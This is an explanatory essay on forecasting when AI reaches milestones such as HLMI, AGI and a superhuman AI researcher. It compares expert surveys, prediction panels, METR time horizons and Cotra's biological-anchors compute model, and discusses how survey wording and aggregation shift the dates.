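# Forecasting AI timelines when expert surveys and difficulty estimates disagree with bets on fast progress

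## What a timeline forecast says, and how far apart the forecasts are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every job that people now do. AI researchers, professional forecasters, economists and AI companies make such forecasts. A regulator who expects AI to reach that level in 2028 has different work to do this year from one who expects it in 2060.

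Over the past five years, expert forecasts have moved from mid-century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. But forecasts still differ. In early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers at the time had a midpoint of 2047. By November 2026, one group of forecasters thought AI would probably take over AI research during 2027.

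### One date, many probabilities

A date such as "2040" normally comes from a probability distribution, which gives a chance for each possible year and some chance that the milestone never comes. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening. The tails are the probabilities of dates much earlier or much later than the median.

These numbers can differ widely for one person. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is therefore 2034, but his most likely single year, or mode, is much earlier. The first 25% is spread over only the few years up to the end of 2027, at something near 10% a year. The next 25% is spread over seven years, at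 under 4% a year, and the 25% after that over eleven years, at little more than 2% a year. That puts the mode at or near 2027 and the "10% by" year no later than 2027. Someone could reasonably quote Alexander as expecting AGI in either 2027 or 2034.

Timeline forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, because a future event cannot happen earlier than today but can happen arbitrarily late. This tail makes the median later than the mode. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a dated scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025 to keep readers from mistaking the year in the title for their median.

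Group forecasts have the same spread, and disagreement between members can add to it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then merge the curves, with room for judgement at both steps. Adamczewski prefers to report two points on the merged curve instead of a median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the points for a 20% and an 80% chance were 55 years apart. A curve that wide can mean that each member is unsure, or that confident members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper of a monthly survey known as LEAP, attributes about half of the variation to each.

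AGI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can score a 20% forecast of it by counting cases. Forecasters can show their calibration on other questions. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. That record may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

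### What the milestones demand

In a 2026 post on his newsletter, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks "Time until what?" His answers range from the first AI system with a particular capability, through visible effects on the physical world, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Most published forecasts concern capabilities, but even those differ in how much work the AI must cover, which humans it must beat and at what cost.

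The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the narrowest milestone, since an SAR need not be any good at other work, such as law or nursing. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that SAR is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

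LEAP's definition of AGI covers far more occupations but does not require robots. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

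Lifland and colleagues also forecast a harder milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses "superintelligence" in nearly the same sense, to mean AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

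AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the broadest definitions. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work, and respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The "full automation" that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, forecasts is probably similar, although Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's date without defining the term.

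An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in December 2024 the surveyed researchers gave HLMI a median of 2042 and FAOL a median of 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The survey's authors say the reason is unclear, though they think the different definitions and framings may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the survey's instruction about feasibility rules out this reading, so at most some respondents considered deployment anyway.

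Alexander forecasts deployment separately. In Astral Codex Ten, the "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of AI models on software tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours completes about four in five tasks that would take the expert three hours, however long the model runs. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and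 6 minutes.

LEAP's experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours, a full working day, by 2030, and their median forecast for AGI was 2050. The typical panellist therefore expects about twenty years between an AI that reliably finishes day-long software tasks and one that outperforms strong professionals across office work. Forecasters who extrapolate the horizon to an early AGI date expect a much shorter gap.

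### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date of answer | Milestone | Median date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, provided most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, same proviso | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
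| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Patel |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 (an expectation, without a stated median) | Patel |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR, provided nobody deliberately slows development much | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

The dates run from 2027 to 2050, a spread of 23 years, but the gap between HLMI and FAOL within a single survey is 56 years. If the first row used FAOL instead of HLMI, the AI researchers' date would move from the middle of the range to nearly half a century after all the others, with the same survey answers. Dates that are far apart are therefore weak evidence of disagreement until one has checked that they refer to the same thing.

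The dates in the LEAP rows are also conditional. Experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median of 2050 assumes that this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% given for 2050 and the 75% given for 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because group medians do not multiply exactly, but it puts the experts further from the early forecasters than the table suggests.

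Some of the spread arises because the forecasts were made at different times. The AI Impacts researchers replied almost two years before the forecasters in the last three rows. In earlier rounds of their survey, the median date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It barely moved in six years, then came twelve years earlier in little more than one, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round. If the latest pace had continued, the median would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. That extrapolation is guesswork, and LEAP gives a reason to doubt it. Its experts answered well over a year after the AI Impacts researchers, about a milestone that leaves out physical work, and still chose a later date.

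Individual forecasts changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, before any of this happened.

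The remaining disagreement is real, and it is clearest when two people estimate the probability of the same event. In November 2026, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, producing AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Both agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability, although the table puts Erdil's forecast thirteen years from that of Kokotajlo's group. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is also consistent with a median of 2040. That 20% is the chance that AI research takes off on its own within a few years, which Erdil considers possible but poorly supported, and most of the remaining probability lies much later.

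The early forecasters and the surveyed experts are further apart. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 on the same proviso, or about 20% overall. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI between a 35% and 65% chance before 2028. TED-AI requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, so the difference in milestones should make the TED-AI forecast the later one. Some of the gap comes from differences in definitions, assumptions and timing. LEAP's question requires a commercial product and a panel willing to recognise it, the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and METR's estimate came out between the two forecasts. Those differences might account for several years, but hardly for the whole gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and roughly even odds by the end of 2027. People who have read the same evidence also differ by less. After METR's estimate, Mowshowitz still put the chance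 of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

Anyone planning around these dates has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Does the difficulty of predicting AI justify giving early dates more weight, as some argue, or does it widen the distribution in both directions? Expert surveys tend to give late dates, as do difficulty estimates, which are judgements of how much work, computing power or discovery still separates us from a milestone. How much should they count against trends and the views of company insiders? When a specialist calls a problem "at least a decade away", does that justify a near-zero chance for the next few years, or only a late median with a substantial early tail?

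## The case for starting from expert surveys

A large survey of researchers has some clear advantages as a starting point for a forecaster with no settled view of AI timelines. Thousands of people who study and build AI systems give their dates separately. They qualify by publishing research, whether or not their employer sells AI products. AI Impacts has also asked researchers nearly identical questions since 2016, so changes in the answers probably reflect changes of opinion.

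If researchers err in different directions, combining many of their answers cancels some of their errors, but it doesn't reduce errors that the whole field shares.

An older poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave similar dates. The median respondent, polled in 2012 and 2013, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' latest median for HLMI, 2042, falls within the 2040 to 2050 range. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the two polls used different samples and AI Impacts' respondents put the date around 2060 in both its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

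### From an invitation to a median date

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 answers.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, puts the 10% response rate in context by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the analysis predicted only about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A low rate distorts the result only if people who reply hold different views from people who don't. AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation gave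 the topic as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the end.

AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of many researchers who had not replied in 2023. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as the average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Judging by this difference, a complete response would have made the median slightly earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. That would make the median too early, and a higher response rate would not correct it.

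Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording). Analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This smooth curve rises from 0% towards 100%, and two numbers fix its shape. For every future year, they average the probabilities on all the curves. The median date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

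| Round | Answers analysed | HLMI median | Years away | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) in the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives both dates for 2024. Some publications give the 2022 HLMI date as 2060 because AI Impacts later cleaned the data again, which shifted the result slightly.

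In the column of waiting times, the wait for HLMI shortened by eight years between 2016 and 2022, but six of those years were just the time that passed between the surveys. The wait then halved between 2022 and 2024, from 37 years to 18, as researchers changed their minds. Most of that change came in a period of roughly fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Respondents' forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Grace and colleagues also asked about individual tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and 32 of these questions appeared in both 2022 and 2023. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, while HLMI moved by more than a decade and FAOL by 48 years. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that the endpoint moved by decades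 when the steps toward it moved by only a year, and this suggests that respondents are unsure of their distant dates.

### What the wording and the arithmetic do

AI Impacts assigns the two wordings at random, so a systematic difference between the two groups' answers must come from the wording. Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent who saw the fixed-probabilities wording gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent who saw the fixed-years wording put that chance at 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years.

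After curve fitting, the two halves of the sample crossed 50% at 17 and 34 years, or around 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues write that they give the two wordings equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate. That is reasonable, but a survey using only one of the wordings could have moved the published date by a decade even if the researchers' views were the same.

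Adamczewski tested the later steps in a reanalysis of the 2023 answers. Replacing the fitted curves with ones that match all three points exactly barely changed the combined result. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but some were poor because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot pass through three arbitrary points. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

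The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some early year at 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is about 15% and their median is 2%, because the 60% estimate accounts for most of the mean but doesn't affect the median. In later years, a minority of doubters pulls the mean down instead. Using medians instead of means therefore leaves the 50% date for each question about the same but puts less probability on very early and very late dates. Adamczewski prefers the median because it is mathematically convenient, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

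For anyone worried about early arrival, the choice between using means and medians to combine forecasts deserves more attention than the median date. Using means, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task (HLMI) by 2027, within four years of the survey. Adamczewski reads a 20% chance by 2031 off the same curve. People often cite this survey for its late date, but it also gave these substantial chances of early arrival. Most of that early probability came from a minority of respondents, and using medians would have removed much of it.

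When Adamczewski pooled the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Few respondents seem to know how far apart they are. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

### Fifty-six years between two similar questions

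The gap between the 2024 medians, 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, is strange. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a similar gap in the 2023 results and asks whether researchers really expect AI to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and then remain unable to do human jobs for generations. He suspects that respondents are choosing not to think very hard about the question.

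AI Impacts puts different versions of a question to different random groups, so the contradiction is between two groups, and individual researchers may never have had to reconcile the two dates. That makes them look less careless, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. Random groups of this size should hold nearly the same views on average, so differences between the questions must produce most of the gap.

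Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the half-century gap, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to explain the gap, unless the respondents asked about occupations expected a catastrophe. Some respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work, or as requiring adoption despite the instructions.

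The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, and give a date for that too. Someone who has just said 2090 for one job would contradict themselves by saying 2045 for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such prompt, and may picture typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, the FAOL date of 2098 is the more considered answer, and the HLMI date of 2042 is closer to a date for most tasks than for all of them.

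Another result from the 2023 round supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI that year than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL. But the comparison is loose, because HLMI requires success in the slowest area as well as the median one.

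The gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians in 2024 is about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI median since 2016. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about how opinion is changing than about the date itself. Even the changes need some care, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI median moved two years earlier while the FAOL median moved 28 years later. Both have moved earlier in each round since.

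Readers mostly hear about only the HLMI question. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts described its own headline as biased because it left out the FAOL answers. To correct for this, Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073 for the 2023 round.

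Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but the pooled date is hard to interpret. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of researchers put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near 0% and another put it near 100%, so a figure of 50% would describe few of them. It is probably better to consider both dates. A forecaster starting from the 2024 round can use 2042 as a provisional median for HLMI, but the FAOL answers are a reason to leave a lot of probability on much later dates.

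### The same people, asked repeatedly

LEAP surveys the same people every month, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the panel compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public. Because members stay on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

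The institute asked panellists in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average rating rose only slightly among the 264 people who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating.

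The experts' 2050 date for AGI also comes from the spring wave, the panel's eighth, and assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave such agreement an 80% chance, which lowers their probability of AGI from 50% to about 40% by 2050, and from 75% to about 60% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, so their conditional median of 2047 implies a probability of about 40% by that year.

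The multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Suppose three panel members each estimate the chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and the chance that, if so, this will happen by 2050. The first gives 100% and 20%, the second 80% and 90%, and the third 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each member's two estimates gives overall chances by 2050 of 20%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%.

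The error disappears if the members who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because each member then has the same rank on both questions. Optimism about AI probably influences both answers in this way, so 40% is likely to be near the true figure, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

Asking when panellists will agree that AGI exists gives the question a clear way to be settled, which "when will AGI exist?" lacks. But it also adds a delay. If AGI arrives in 2045 and half the panel is convinced only in 2049, the correct answer is 2049. A panellist who expects colleagues to keep raising their standards for AGI should therefore give a late date, even if they expect the technology early.

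Similar wording caused a dispute over an earlier LEAP question about scenarios of AI progress. Panellists had to predict what other panellists would say, so their answers were not direct estimates of how likely each scenario was. For example, a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, and that 30% of the panel would call it rapid, would answer "30%" for the rapid scenario despite thinking it had no chance of happening. The institute corrected its account of the result.

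The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees, and the panellists gave a probability. A smaller ambiguity concerns the definition of AGI. A footnote to the institute's article describes it as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the full definition, but it does not require success in every occupation and has no cost limit. The full definition is the better guide because it is more detailed.

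### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

Companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its survey sample, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts acknowledges this, according to Portfolio. Researchers at these companies seem to expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey by Anthropic, 91% of its staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The figure for US adults was 39%, although the public is not a substitute for academic researchers.

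More responses from company researchers might shift the survey's forecast by a few years. The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. Suppose AI Impacts had added enough company researchers to make up a tenth of the sample, and all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by the early 2040s. The combined curve would then reach 50% where the original reached about 44%. If the original curve is roughly straight between 2031 and 2047, that happens around 2044, three years earlier than the published date.

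So a fairer headcount would change the median only modestly, even on an extreme assumption about what the missing people believe. To move it by decades, one has to argue that each company researcher's forecast should count as much as those of many academics. That argument has some merit, since company researchers work with models before the public sees them. But they have also chosen to work at companies that bet on fast progress, and many stand to gain from it.

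A more serious problem is that the answers are old. Researchers completed the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and the results came out about 21 months later, in September 2026. The median forecast had just moved five years in little more than a year, so the results could easily miss another large shift.

One recent poll may reflect such a shift. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years, which together is about two-thirds of the sample. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier to achieve than beating people at every task. Because the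 sample is small and the milestone is weaker, the poll can't show where the HLMI median stands now.

Outdated answers probably explain only part of why the surveys give late dates, since LEAP's experts still gave 2050 in the spring of 2026. But they too answered before the autumn's developments. A forecaster using either survey at the end of 2026 should therefore probably move its dates earlier, though neither survey shows by how much.

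Another worry is that building AI systems does not teach anyone to forecast them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting ability and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that individual predictions differ so widely that they must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined judgement could still be good. Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments already act on guesses about AI, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes policy. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

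LEAP partly tests whether inexperience at forecasting makes the experts' dates too late. Its superforecasters have the skill that AI researchers supposedly lack, but they gave the same 80% chance of recognised AGI as the experts, and their median date was only three years earlier. According to Todd, they were also slower than AI experts to anticipate the past 18 months of progress. If the researchers' dates are too late, a lack of forecasting practice is unlikely to be the main reason.

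## The case for estimating how much work remains

A survey respondent can write down "2047" without giving a reason, but a forecaster who estimates difficulty has to state how far AI is from a milestone and how fast it is moving, then calculate the date from those two numbers. A reader who disagrees with either number can change it and see how much the date moves. If the date turns out wrong, anyone can check which number caused the error.

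This is easiest with computing power, because it has a unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the compute of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Let R be the training compute that the milestone requires, C the compute available now, and g the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which available compute grows each year. The wait in years is then

T = log10(R/C) / g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose the milestone needs 10^35 FLOP, which is twelve orders of magnitude more. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling, it reaches that level in 24 years, in 2044. If it grows tenfold a year, it gets there in 12 years, in 2032. Raising the requirement a hundredfold adds four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

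A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the requirement and still get a usable date. An error in the speed, g, matters more, because halving it doubles the wait.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the foundation had asked Cotra to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". The report forecast when there would be a "transformative model", a single trained model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

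Nobody knows R for such a model. Cotra estimated it by treating the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough, and asking how much went into "training" the brain. That question has several possible answers. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains the six used in Cotra's report, which are the "anchors" in its name.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. To estimate this, Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

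Three more anchors estimate what it would take to train a neural network that runs at the brain's processing speed. Scaling laws from machine learning indicate how many data points are needed to train the parameters (adjustable values) of such a network. The remaining unknown is how long each data point lasts, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It might be a second for guessing the next word, but could be years for running a company. METR's time horizon is a different measure, which applies to finished models. Cotra split the possible lengths into short, medium and long, and got a separate requirement for each. The genome anchor works in a similar way, but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

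| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached at 0.4 orders a year | Year reached at 1 order a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2032 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2042 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2048 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
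| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2065 | 2038 |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The years in the table come from the formula above, with a starting value of 10^23 FLOP at the beginning of 2020. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's, which put a wide distribution around each median.

The speed of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year is close to what Cotra expected after 2025. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, spending on the largest training run to double every two years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends would multiply "effective compute" (computing power used in training, multiplied by gains from better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year. Cotra also capped the total fall in prices at six orders of magnitude,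 and spending on one run at 1% of the largest national economy.

The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The effective horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty. As the table shows, moving from a short horizon to a long one raises the requirement by five orders of magnitude and delays the date by about 13 years.

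A reader argues in a review posted with Cotra's announcement that every timeline should be derived from some version of this model. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and replace growth in compute with growth in data. This flexibility is a strength of the approach because it lets people who disagree debate the same quantities.

### Where the forecast went wrong

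By February 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast, a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible, but most of the forecast's structure had held up. AI had improved because companies built giant data centres, much as Cotra expected, and the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The forecast was wrong about speed, as effective compute had been growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), on which Alexander relies, gives a similar factor of about 12.

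Alexander blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress above all. Cotra put it at 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least time. The main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that does not exist yet.

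This adjustment made the forecast less accurate. With the study's own rate, g would have been about 0.5, and the twelve orders of magnitude in the example above would have taken 24 years instead of about 30. But most of the error came from the study itself, which measured progress on matching AlexNet, an easy task by then. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

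Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms explain somewhat more than half of the shortfall, and physical compute explains the rest. Cotra's forecasts for prices and spending imply that physical compute would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, but it grew by a factor of 3.6. That comparison is a little unfair, since Cotra expected faster growth before 2025. Cotra had left out the length of training runs, which companies increased.

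The last column of the table applies when effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor, where the middle of Cotra's weights falls, in 2031, and even the evolution anchor before 2040. With its growth rate corrected, Cotra's model therefore belongs with the early forecasts. Its lifetime anchor has also failed a test, because effective compute passed 10^28 FLOP around 2025 and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. The last column also assumes that growth continues at this pace, which requires companies to keep multiplying their spending. If spending reaches a limit of the kind Cotra described, the later anchors will take longer to reach.

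Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI timelines, had already revised the model in 2023. In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of AI progress before the milestone. Davidson let partly capable systems take over some of the research, so that g rises along the way. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It also left only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, according to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson's change can't explain why Cotra's dates were already too late, because in Alexander's judgement AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026. Davidson had also kept the slow estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox puts the growth of effective compute in the original version at only about 2.5 times a year.

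### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked Cotra's method in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, before anyone could check the method's inputs. Yudkowsky also thought the dates were too late, but treated that as a separate issue. Yudkowsky mainly objected to R, arguing that engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains, so the compute that brains or evolution used has no known connection to the compute engineers will need. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) likewise argues that if you don't know what is going on, your guesses will be unconnected to reality, and averaging them won't help.

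According to the same essay, averaging rough guesses often does work because some of the errors cancel. For example, one can estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying and dividing five guessed quantities. If each guess is wrong by a factor of about two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This fails if one of the quantities is irrelevant to the answer. The essay's example is the evolution anchor in Cotra's model, where nematodes perform more than 90% of the computation. How much nematodes compute seems irrelevant to how humans became intelligent, and the essay takes this as a sign that the process that produced the other anchors was faulty too.

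Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the plausible ones in the middle hardly changes the result. This is true of the weights in the table, where the halfway point still falls in the medium-horizon row after removing the lifetime and evolution anchors.

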